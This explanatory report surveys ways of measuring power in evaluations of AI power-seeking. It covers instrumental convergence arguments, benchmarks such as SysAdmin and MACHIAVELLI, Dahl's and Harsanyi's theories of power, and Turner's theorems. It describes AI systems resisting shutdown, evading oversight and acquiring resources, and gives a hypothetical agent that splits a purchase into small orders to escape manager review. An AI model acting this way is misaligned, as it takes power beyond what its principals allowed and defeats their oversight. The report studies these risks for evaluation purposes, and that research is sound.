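# Measuring power in evaluations of AI power-seeking

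## What a measure of AI power has to detect

Power, in the broadest sense, is an agent's capacity to affect what happens. In AI safety, the word mostly comes up in connection with power-seeking, in which an AI system acts to gain or keep more power than its assigned task needs or than its principal (the person or organization it works for) has allowed. Researchers look for power-seeking with evaluations, which are structured tests of a system's abilities or behavior. An evaluation produces a score, so researchers have to decide beforehand what to count. Political scientists and philosophers disagreed about how to measure power long before anyone wanted to measure it in machines, and many of their disagreements also apply to AI.

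### Why evaluators test for power-seeking

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is called instrumental convergence. An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help with the final ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some instrumental goals help with nearly any final goal. The standard example is staying in operation, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off. Money, computing power and information are other examples. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, neither Omohundro nor Bostrom emphasized the word "power", but later writers grouped these goals under that term. One of them, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by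 definition".

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six claims that take Carlsmith's version of the argument from there to catastrophe: (1) by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems, meaning ones with the goals people intend them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

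Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts the middle of this chain. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the third.

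Carlsmith has since moved somewhat toward this view. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* he writes that he left instrumental convergence too amorphous in some of his earlier work, and he lists other conditions that must hold before an AI would seek power. The system must make plans and act on them. It must care about consequences over a period long enough to get power and then use it. It must also prefer seizing power to its best alternative, after accounting for the chance of failure and whatever it dislikes doing along the way. For example, an employee who could use $10 million may still decide against stealing it from her company if she has only even odds of getting away with it and would have to lie, flee the country and live under another name.

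Theory of this kind gives evaluators a reason to look for power-seeking, but they have to run a particular system to learn what it does. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven leading models as administrators of an isolated Linux machine. They defined power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. They set a minimum of resources and permissions for the tasks and flagged a model only when it exceeded that minimum. Across 2,800 tasks, their corrected estimates of the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a related benchmark, with ten models and 1,680 samples, that focuses on resistance to shutdown and resource acquisition. Low rates in tests like these are reassuring only about the kind of power the testers chose to count.

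### From concept to count

An operationalization is a rule that turns a concept into something people can observe and count. "Permissions above the minimum for the task" is one operationalization of power-seeking. An operationalization usually leaves out part of the concept. Robert Dahl argued in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that a definition that captures what people intuitively mean by power will be hard to apply to real cases. He expected researchers to use workable substitutes instead, and these substitutes to differ from one another in important ways.

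*Who's in Charge?* (2026) aimed in principle to measure every form of human disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, but privacy restrictions limited it to single chat transcripts. Its definition therefore covers whether, in a given situation, a user's picture of reality becomes distorted or their value judgments and actions stop being authentic. It does not cover the user's capacities. A user who submits a public comment that does not reflect their own values counts as disempowered, even if they could still submit one that does. This is worth counting, but if a user slowly lost the ability to write such a comment over a hundred conversations, no single transcript would show it. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) repeats a warning that scholars who settle for the aspects of a concept that are easy to operationalize may lose whatever made the concept worth choosing.

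The opposite mistake is to define power so broadly that the definition settles the question and we learn nothing about AI. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful to every agent by definition.

### Power to do things and power over people

This report uses "power" in two senses. Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes, and power-over is the ability to affect what other agents do or get. Dahl illustrates power-over with a police officer who diverts traffic from its usual course at an intersection. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they were already doing so.

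Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows why an argument about AI cannot move from one sense of power to the other without further premises. Someone always loses when another agent gains illegitimate power over them, but an agent can gain power-to without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer gains wealth, and so can do more, while the patients gain abilities too. Instrumental convergence is fundamentally a claim about power-to, because it concerns what helps an agent reach its goals, whereas human disempowerment means that humans lose power. Bales suggests several premises that could connect the two. An AI system might take control of people to use their labor or to stop them from switching it off. It might also use up land, energy or money that people needed, without trying to control anyone.

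Parietti follows Peter Morriss in treating power-over, the ability to get other people to act, as one kind of power-to. That seems right conceptually, but the two still need separate measures, because the number of things an agent can do may rise while nobody else loses anything.

Having power, using it and seeking it are also different. Suppose an agent holds an administrator password for a payroll server and never logs in. It has power over the payroll. If it logs in and changes a salary, it has used that power. If it lacks the password and searches old emails for it when its task is to fix a printer, it is seeking power, whether or not the search succeeds. A log of the agent's actions would show the changed salary and the search, but not the unused password. Political theorists use the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of treating power as present only where someone visibly exercises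 it.

Evaluators similarly distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it is inclined to do. Azarm and colleagues score only propensity and ignore whether the model completes its task. An agent whose owner had freely given it very wide authority could get a perfect score on such a test and still hold more power than an agent that failed.

### Three dangers that call for different measures

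The first danger is a sudden takeover by an AI system. Much of the older literature assumes a system with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological and general lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith explains why this assumption matters so much. A system that can win easily, and by many routes, has little reason to fear failure and can pick a route it does not mind taking, so even a mild preference for having taken over is enough to make it try. Tarsney likewise concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. To detect this danger, a measure has to capture what a system could do against determined opposition before the system has tried. A record of good behavior is little evidence against the danger, since the system may have had no opportunity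 worth taking.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a second danger, in which no AI system needs to seek power in any coordinated way. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US economic output, and pay for human labor has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems replace human workers and decision-makers because they are cheaper or better, that dependence weakens, and people lose some of the influence they have through voting, striking and spending. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally wealthy world. In the relative case, output would be rising and a test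 of any single agent might show no problem, so only a measure of what people themselves can still bring about would detect the change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this type for their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection concerns how likely the gradual loss is, and an evaluator can accept it and still measure human influence over time, which would help show whether the loss is happening at all.

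The third danger is that a few people use AI to gain power over everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, borrows its definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favors, including over the resistance of others. In the extreme case, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A head of state who once needed generals and officials, any of whom might refuse an order, could rely on loyal AI systems instead. Because those systems would be doing exactly what their principal asked, they would not be seeking power by the definition at the head of this section, and a test for power-seeking would not detect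 the danger.

### The complaint that nobody says which power

Given this variety, one would expect arguments about AI risk to begin by saying what kind of power they concern. Thorstad observes that few of them discuss it at any length. He points to Bales, who distinguishes three things that human disempowerment could mean:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Power over someone can be legitimate, as with a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit.
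- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, company and meaningful things to do.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. Bales notes that an AI system might direct human labor by becoming wealthy and paying wages, which need not make anyone's daily life much worse. In the relative case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the population would be comfortable and disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Thorstad stresses that several of these outcomes could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

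He adds that one leading formal result uses none of the three. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about when optimal behavior involves seeking power, which they defined roughly as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent can seek power in that sense for a benign goal, such as saving the whales. Thorstad therefore asks what exactly it means to say that AI systems will seek power, and how power in that sense leads to the catastrophe.

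A natural response is to define power more precisely, as Tarsney does for power-to. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to prefer one position to another if the first offers everything the second does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases we often cannot use his definition to tell which option carries more power unless we already know what the agent wants.

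Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, cites Thorstad's criticism and builds a definition to avoid it. The setting is an AI advisor that can only talk, and a person who follows some fraction of its advice. Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It must not depend on a guess about how likely various goals are, which critics regard as the weak point of the formal theorems.
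2. It must track the ability to make outcomes different. How good the reachable outcomes happen to be is a matter of luck.
3. It must read exactly zero when the advisor's messages change nothing, and must match the power of a direct actor when the person always complies.
4. It must allow subtraction, so that a loss of power comes out as a number.

He then defines power separately for the two parties. The person's power is what they can still guarantee no matter what the advisor says. The advisor's power is how far it can push events from the course they would have taken without it. The definitions deliberately differ so that the advisor's power includes its ability to cause damage, which is a threat.

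Once the terms are defined, one can prove or refute claims about disempowerment. In one of Oberman's worked examples, an advisor acting optimally for its own reward cultivates the person's reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds, but never when they last fifteen. This answers Thorstad's first question well for one person and one advisor, but it doesn't answer the second, because nothing in the model adds individual losses up to a catastrophe for humanity. Oberman also acknowledges that the model uses a fixed level of unassisted competence as its baseline, although a person's real competence fades with disuse.

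### Writing a specification before choosing a measure

Evaluators should write down which power they mean before choosing a number for it. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin argues that anyone who discusses power as a kind of causation must at least state or imply who influences whom, and with respect to what. Weber's definition adds resistance, entrenchment adds the question of reversal, and Oberman's sixteenth round shows that the length of the relationship can change the answer. Evaluators therefore have six things to specify: whose power it is, over whom, over which matters, for how long, against what resistance, and whether anyone can reverse it.

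Dahl's vocabulary helps to fill in the answers. His example is the power of the US President over the Senate. The *base* is the stock of resources the President could exploit, such as patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. The *means* are the ways of exploiting it, for instance a promise of a judgeship or a threat to veto. The *scope* is the set of responses the President can obtain, such as the passing of a bill. The *amount* is a matter of probability: the chances might be nine in ten that the Senate will let a veto stand if the President promises judgeships to five key senators. (Dahl's formula for the amount compares that probability with the probability when the President does nothing.)

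Dahl insists that base and means are only indirect evidence of power. They matter when comparing power because they lead us to expect a difference in how other people respond. For example, Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. In Dahl's terms, that is a fact about base, and it does not establish what those companies could get anyone to do.

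Dahl also warned against reducing power to a single score. He could get each of ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would have preferred to leave town, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from staying past the time limit. He thought any judgment about which had more power would be arbitrary, because no valid method combines scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability on one scale.

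Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, found that measures of this kind leave out cost. He argued that an adequate measure must include what it costs A to acquire or use power over B, and what it costs B to refuse. The cost to B gives the strength of A's power, since it shows how much reason B has to comply. Two agents may each obtain compliance nine times in ten, one because refusing is ruinous and the other because nobody has bothered to refuse. Their compliance rates would diverge once people had a reason to object.

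### The specification for a purchasing agent

A hypothetical furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber, fittings and packaging, and spends $200,000 a month. The agent can place orders of up to $5,000 by itself, and these add up to $120,000 a month. For the remaining $80,000, it ranks the offers and one of three managers decides. In a trial, managers chose the agent's preferred supplier for 40 percent of the spending when they saw the offers without a ranking, and for 90 percent when they saw the ranking.

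| Item | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Whose power | The agent's, as the furniture maker has set it up |
| Over whom | Three managers; about forty suppliers |
| Over which matters (scope) | Choice of supplier, price and delivery terms; no say over hiring or product design |
| For how long | One year of operation, with supply contracts of up to two years |
| Against what resistance | Managers who read the ranking and can reopen the offers; suppliers who can sell elsewhere |
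| Can anyone reverse it | Access: within minutes. Signed contracts: only when they end. Lost buying skills: after months of hiring and training |
| Base | Purchasing account, price history, the managers' trust |
| Means | Placing small orders, ranking offers, setting terms |
| Amount | Sole decision on $120,000 a month; a shift of 50 percentage points on the other $80,000, or $40,000 |
| Cost of using the power | Close to nothing per order or ranking |
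| Cost of refusing | For a manager, two hours of comparing offers by hand; for one small supplier, a customer that buys 35 percent of its output |

Adding the $120,000 and the $40,000 to say that the agent controls $160,000 a month would mix two different things. The $120,000 is spending that the agent decides alone, though much of it might have gone to the same suppliers anyway. The $40,000 is a measured change in what other people chose. Harsanyi's costs also differ between the managers and the small supplier. The managers follow the agent because it saves them an afternoon, and one bad delivery might make them stop, while the supplier could lose a third of its business.

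The table also helps show what power-seeking would look like here. Suppose the agent needs $12,000 worth of timber and places three orders of $4,000 so that no manager sees the purchase. Its formal permissions have not changed, but its scope has grown because it now decides alone on a purchase that its principal had reserved for a person.

Changing the first row changes the danger under study. If the vendor can alter the agent's instructions remotely and runs the same agent for a thousand firms of this size, it could direct $120 million of spending a month, while each firm's own table would look as harmless as before. An evaluator worried about gradual disempowerment would look at the row on reversal and ask whether anyone at the firm could still do the buying after five years.

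### Three tests for a measure, and the candidates

With a specification in hand, one can judge a proposed measure by three tests.

A measure is *tractable* if an evaluator can compute or estimate it from data they can get. The purchasing figures are tractable if the evaluator has the firm's records and can run a short trial. An average over every goal an agent might have in an open-ended world is intractable, at least without heavy simplification.

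A measure is *faithful* if it rises and falls with the danger it is meant to track. The transcript-based definition in *Who's in Charge?* is tractable and faithfully tracks distortions within a conversation, but it would not faithfully track long-term loss of ability.

A measure is *gameable* if an agent or a developer can improve the score while the underlying power stays the same. An agent could game a measure based only on order size by placing three small orders instead of one large one. Thorstad gives a formal example, in which an agent can either keep acting or enter a single shutdown state. Suppose that state is replaced with a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can never leave, and where it does nothing except count sheep. By a count of reachable options, shutting down now gives the agent more power than staying in the world.

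The candidate measures differ mainly in what they count:

- Control of resources counts the money, computing power, permissions and other assets at an agent's disposal.
- The range of outcomes an agent could bring about has several versions, among them Turner's average over goals, *empowerment* (the most information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry into future states of its environment) and *goal-attainment capability* (the probability that the agent would reach a given goal if it pursued it).
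- Influence over other people's choices is the change in what people do because of what the agent does.
- Pivotality is how often a voter's change of vote would change a collective decision, which the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index calculate in different ways.
- Control of the agenda covers who decides which options come up, in what order and against what default.
- The power people keep is a measure taken on the human side, which Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base on people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) aggregates across a population and over time.

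## Counting the resources an agent controls

The simplest way to measure an agent's power is to list and total the resources it controls, such as money, computing power, passwords, data and staff. This measures what Dahl calls the base of power. Unlike a log of actions, the list also includes unused power, such as an administrator password the agent has never entered.

The resources an agent controls differ in kind, so their total is a composite indicator, a single number that combines several different measures. The Human Development Index, for example, combines measures of health, education and income. To build a composite indicator, an evaluator lists the resources, converts them to a common scale, gives each a weight and combines them. The evaluator's choices at each step can change the result.

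### From an inventory to a score

Suppose the furniture maker with the purchasing agent adds a second AI agent to maintain its computers, and wants to know which agent holds more power. Neither agent owns anything, so the evaluator needs a rule for what counts as control. A workable rule is to count whatever an agent can use or commit without anyone's approval. Under this rule, the purchasing agent's list includes $120,000 of monthly spending but not the $80,000 that managers decide on. The evaluator must also avoid double counting, since a bank login and the money in the account are one resource. If an agent can give orders to other agents, the resources those agents control belong on its list too.

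Dollars, machine-hours and passwords cannot be added together, so the evaluator divides each holding by the firm's total.

| Resource | Firm's monthly total | Purchasing agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $240,000 | $120,000 (0.50) | $12,000 (0.05) |
| Computing time | 2,000 machine-hours | 100 (0.05) | 1,600 (0.80) |
| Systems it can alter | 20 | 3 (0.15) | 14 (0.70) |

The evaluator then multiplies each share by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the purchasing agent scores (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3, or 0.23. Other choices give other answers:

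| Weights and scale | Purchasing agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Money 0.70, the others 0.15 each | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Money 0.50, the others 0.25 each | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Same weights as the row above, but dividing by the larger agent's holding instead of the firm's total | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Every row compares the same agents. If the other two resources split the remaining weight equally, the purchasing agent ranks first whenever the weight on money is above about 0.59. The last two rows use the same weights but rank the agents differently, because the choice of scale also weights the resources, though less visibly.

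Adding up an agent's shares of different resources lets plenty of one make up for having none of another. An agent with a huge computing allowance but no permission to alter anything would still get a fairly high score. Multiplying the shares would give it zero, which may be too low if it could rent out the computing time and buy what it lacks.

Political scientists have run into these problems when ranking countries by power. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin gives the example of a 1975 formula by Ray Cline, a former CIA official. Cline added up scores for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the total by the sum of his scores for strategic purpose and national will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Cline gave high marks for purpose to countries with clear plans for "international aggrandizement", and he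 gave the Soviet Union 0.8 and the United States 0.3. Because purpose was part of the multiplier, his opinion of a country's ambition changed how much its material resources counted.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls the selection and weighting of variables in formulas for national power essentially arbitrary, and notes that analysts then check the result by whether the ranking seems right. The inputs can also be unreliable. When Nigeria updated its economic statistics in 2014, its measured GDP grew by 89 percent, which would have made the country almost twice as powerful under many of these formulas. Kitchen thinks adding works best within economic, financial and technological matters, where the components have prices. By that standard, an evaluator could reasonably combine an agent's budget and its rented computing time into one dollar figure, but the right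 to alter the payroll has no obvious price.

### MACHIAVELLI: adding up power in text games

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels record, among other things, how each choice affects the player's power, which the benchmark defines as the ability to influence the state of the world.

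Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give the formula. An evaluator lets the agent play a game *k* times and calculates:

Power = (1/*k*) × the sum, over all *k* playthroughs, of (energy + money + well-being + influence)

Energy is physical energy, in watts, and money is economic power. Well-being is the agent's effect on how well other characters fare, and influence is its effect on its own or others' social status. Each term is summed over all the scenes in a playthrough. For example, if the four terms add up to 14 in one playthrough and 6 in another, the agent's power is the average, 10. Evaluators then scale the scores so that an agent choosing at random averages 100. If random play averages 8 in this game before scaling, the agent scores 125.

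Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only to maximize game points tended toward power-seeking and other Machiavellian behavior. They also trained a version with an "artificial conscience", which lowers an action's score when a language model predicts harm, and had GPT-4 play the games with and without instructions to be good. These systems are now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful for showing how the measure works in practice than for judging current models.

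The 2025 study reran much of the experiment on ten of the games, with the small open model Llama 2 7B in place of GPT-4. It also tried steering agents after training, using a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to estimate how likely each action is to have an unwanted attribute. The steered agent's chance of picking an action is (1 − α) times its original chance plus α times the chance the classifier would give to picking it. For example, if the original chance is 0.8, the classifier's is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the steered agent's chance is 0.5.

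| Agent | Game points | Power (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained for points, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Llama 2, plain prompt | 12.8 | 101.0 |
| Llama 2, moral prompt | 12.4 | 99.4 |
| Trained for points, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Trained for points, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 87.9 |

The artificial conscience removed most of the extra power and reduced the agent's points by two. Steering lowered power further but cut points by roughly half or more. A low power score can also mean that an agent is bad at the game. The Llama agents, for example, had low power scores but played little better than chance.

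Other results also call for caution. Scores varied enormously between games around the average of 164. For the agent trained for points, the physical component averaged 173 with a standard deviation of 193. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents against one component at a time. Agents with access to the true labels could cut social influence to 31 or money to 39, but their total power still averaged 89, so reducing one component evidently does little to reduce the others. Agents with lower power scores also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer lying as a milder alternative to violence. Steering an agent toward a lower power score might therefore make it deceive people more, which is also a concern for takeover risk.

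The formula has no explicit weights, so every component has a weight of one and the labeling scale determines how much a dollar counts relative to a watt. It also sums over scenes, so an agent that survives longer can score higher without gaining power any faster. Finally, it mixes resources, such as money an agent can use to influence people, with their effects, such as a change in someone's well-being.

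The labels make all of this easy to calculate. Each choice leads to exactly one next scene, so *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), which reuses the games with another small model, could take an action's labels from the scene that follows. The calculation is much harder without the labels. The classifiers in the steering experiment caught 85 percent of the actions with physical impact, but judging from their reported accuracy scores, only about one in nine of the actions they flagged had any.

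### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would be a composite measure of power in the AI industry. It covers the power of people and organizations over one another, not the power of AI systems. The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each group's power over each other group, the index would record six things: Dahl's base, means, scope and amount (which the proposal calls "degree"), and Harsanyi's costs to each side. Four groups have twelve relationships, since the government's power over companies differs from the companies' power over the government. That makes 72 entries, and someone would still have to choose how to measure each one.

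The proposal covers only the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building a composite measure, and does not choose the indicators. For the next stage, the designers suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and respond again until their views settle. The experts would choose the indicators and decide whether different kinds of power can be compared. The designers accept that the indicators will be imperfect, and give the example of counting an organization's press releases to estimate its influence over the political agenda.

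In principle this is much better than a list of resources, because it measures what the resources can get people to do. In practice it may be hard to keep it from becoming such a list again. The designers' first impression is that the technology sector is gaining power relative to everyone else, and they cite cheaper hardware, more private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are changes in bases of power. Data on investment are easier to find than data on what a university would lose by refusing a company's request.

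### Resources are a means to power

The philosopher Peter Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of treating the resources that produce power as power itself. Kitchen illustrates this with a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. The whiskey could make someone drunk, but only if they drink it, and the effect depends on their weight, their experience with alcohol and the company they are in. Similarly, the purchasing agent's $120,000 gives it a lot of power over a small supplier that needs the orders, but hardly any over a large timber company with a waiting list.

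Baldwin goes further and argues that we cannot tell whether something is a resource until we know who is trying to get whom to do what. Oil was not a power resource before people had a use for it. Some resources become liabilities in the wrong setting. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with a nuclear attack would be sure to lose. When a country with great resources fails to get its way, Baldwin's explanation is that its resources were suited to a different task, whereas analysts tend to say that it used them badly.

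He objects that the first explanation protects the analyst, because a failure can always be blamed on a lack of skill or will, however bad the original list was. Evaluators of AI could make the same mistake. If an agent with a high resource score cannot get past a simple approval process, they might conclude that it wasn't trying, when they had actually counted resources that were useless for the purpose.

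Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that the vehicle fallacy is no fallacy if we measure resources relationally. The power of money, for instance, depends on how much everyone else has. *Power and luck* (2012) quotes his view that actors have social power because of the resources they bring to a bargain with others. Because the power of a resource can depend on what others hold, evaluations have good reason to record shares instead of totals. Totals would miss the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people's wealth could keep rising while their share of the economy shrank.

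But if the value of a resource depends on who else holds what, the evaluator must study those other people as well, and the measure is no longer a simple list. Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that access to resources does not identify a stable causal capacity, meaning one that works across a wide range of social conditions. So we should not expect a given sum of money to give an agent the same amount of power in every setting.

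### Resource counts as an early warning

Counting resources is still useful in practice despite these objections, because an early warning does not have to measure power exactly. Some resources serve many purposes, and even Baldwin expects money, time and information to be among the most versatile, although he insists that no political resource converts as easily as money does in a market. An AI agent that planned to copy itself, hire people or resist shutdown would probably need money, computing power or credentials first. An unexplained increase in any of these would be visible before the agent used them. Evaluators already look for such increases. Resource acquisition is one of five categories in the SysAdmin benchmark, where Azarm and colleagues report an average rate of 0.87 percent from their automated judge.

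Such a warning also avoids most of the trouble with weights. If an agent gains any resource without losing another, its total rises under any positive weights. Evaluators can therefore compare an agent with its own past more safely than with another agent. They can also skip the total and set a separate limit for each resource, such as $120,000 of spending and three systems for the purchasing agent.

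Within one organization, an agent's resources are easy to count because invoices, access lists and cloud bills already contain most of the data, unless the agent hides its holdings or splits them between accounts. Counting is much harder across companies, where evaluators often have to rely on spending instead. Overruns and corruption can raise spending without adding any capability, as Kitchen notes of defense budgets.

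The weak point of this measure is faithfulness, because the score may not reflect how much power an agent has. Suppose the maintenance agent gains access to a fifteenth system, which holds the firm's only backups. With equal weights, its score rises by less than 0.02, but it can now destroy every copy of the firm's records. If the firm lets the purchasing agent buy another $24,000 worth of cardboard boxes a month, that agent's score rises by twice as much as the maintenance agent's did. An AI advisor that controls no money, machines or passwords scores zero, even if the head of the company does everything it suggests.

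## Measuring the range of outcomes an agent could bring about

An evaluator can measure an agent's power by what it could make happen, rather than by what it holds. Access to a firm's only backups matters because the agent could destroy the firm's records. Money adds no power if it doesn't change what the agent could bring about. Abilities that the agent has never used also count. The evaluator needs a list of possible outcomes and a way to compare the sets of outcomes that different agents could bring about.

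### Averaging over many goals

The best-known formula comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that reached its final form in 2021. They model the agent's world as a finite list of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for a goal, since an agent with that goal wants to spend its time in states with high numbers. Turner and colleagues calculate how well the agent could do at each goal and take the average:

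Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the state the agent is in now.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent.
- *R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state.
- *V\**(*s*, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect from *s* onward if it acted perfectly for *R*.
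- E is the average over all the reward functions the evaluator considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step, so the result does not grow without limit for very patient agents.

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent is about to sign a permanent, exclusive contract with one of *k* suppliers. Each contract is a state that the agent can never leave, and its reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Whatever the rewards turn out to be, the agent picks the supplier with the highest one, *M*, and collects it at every later step. The discounted total is γ*M* + γ²*M* + ... = γ*M* / (1 − γ), which the fraction in front reduces to *M*. Power is therefore the average of the largest of *k* random numbers.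 The chance that all of them fall below *x* is *x*ᵏ, so the average of the largest is *k*/(*k* + 1). The agent's power is 1/2 with one supplier, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 0.9 with nine.

An agent with no choice still scores 1/2 here, because a destination it did not choose is worth 1/2 on average. The formula therefore fails Oberman's requirement that a measure be zero when the agent can change nothing, though in this example the evaluator could subtract the 1/2. Each extra option also adds less to the score than the one before. A second supplier adds 0.17, and a tenth adds less than 0.01.

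Power under this formula depends on whether the agent can stay in a state, not just on how many states it can reach. A very patient agent that can visit a second state but must return to the first after each visit has a power of 7/12, or about 0.58. This is more than it would have with only one state, but less than if it could stay in either state.

### The number depends on the assumed goals

The uniform distribution is only one possible assumption. Suppose instead that each supplier is worth either 1 or 0 to the agent. Any given supplier has a 1 percent chance of being worth 1 to a picky agent and a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 to an easygoing agent.

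| Suppliers on offer | Uniform rewards | Picky agent | Easygoing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Going from 3 suppliers to 99 raises power by about a third under uniform rewards and more than twentyfold for the picky agent, but makes almost no difference for the easygoing agent. Turner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the evaluator is certain that the agent's only goal is to be in the shutdown state. Being shut down then gives the agent the most power possible.

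The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the world into states, as Thorstad's network of sheep-counting states illustrates. If an evaluator records paying for the same contract by card or by bank transfer as two final states with independent rewards, one supplier counts as two and measured power rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues deal with the first of these problems by comparing positions across many assumptions. They take a distribution of goals and swap the rewards between states in every possible way. For example, an agent might care only about which of four final states it ends up in, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

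Their theorems generalize this kind of count. One position offers at least as many options as another if, after the states are relabeled, it contains a copy of everything the other offers. In that case, for any distribution of goals the evaluator starts with, at least as many of its rearrangements give the first position more power than the second as give it less. Under some further conditions, moving to the first position also tends to be the best action. For agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, the theorems imply that most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other arrangements of the board. Most ways of assigning rewards to those arrangements favor staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

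The action that leads to more power is not always the better choice for most goals. In one example, an agent can go north to a state with a power of 3/4 or northeast to a state with a power of 2/3. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, going northeast is the better choice two-thirds of the time. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals for which the northern state is much better can raise that state's power, even though going there is worse for most goals.

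The theorems also assume an agent that acts perfectly in a finite world it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of imperfect decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them toward different goals. It also shows that a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

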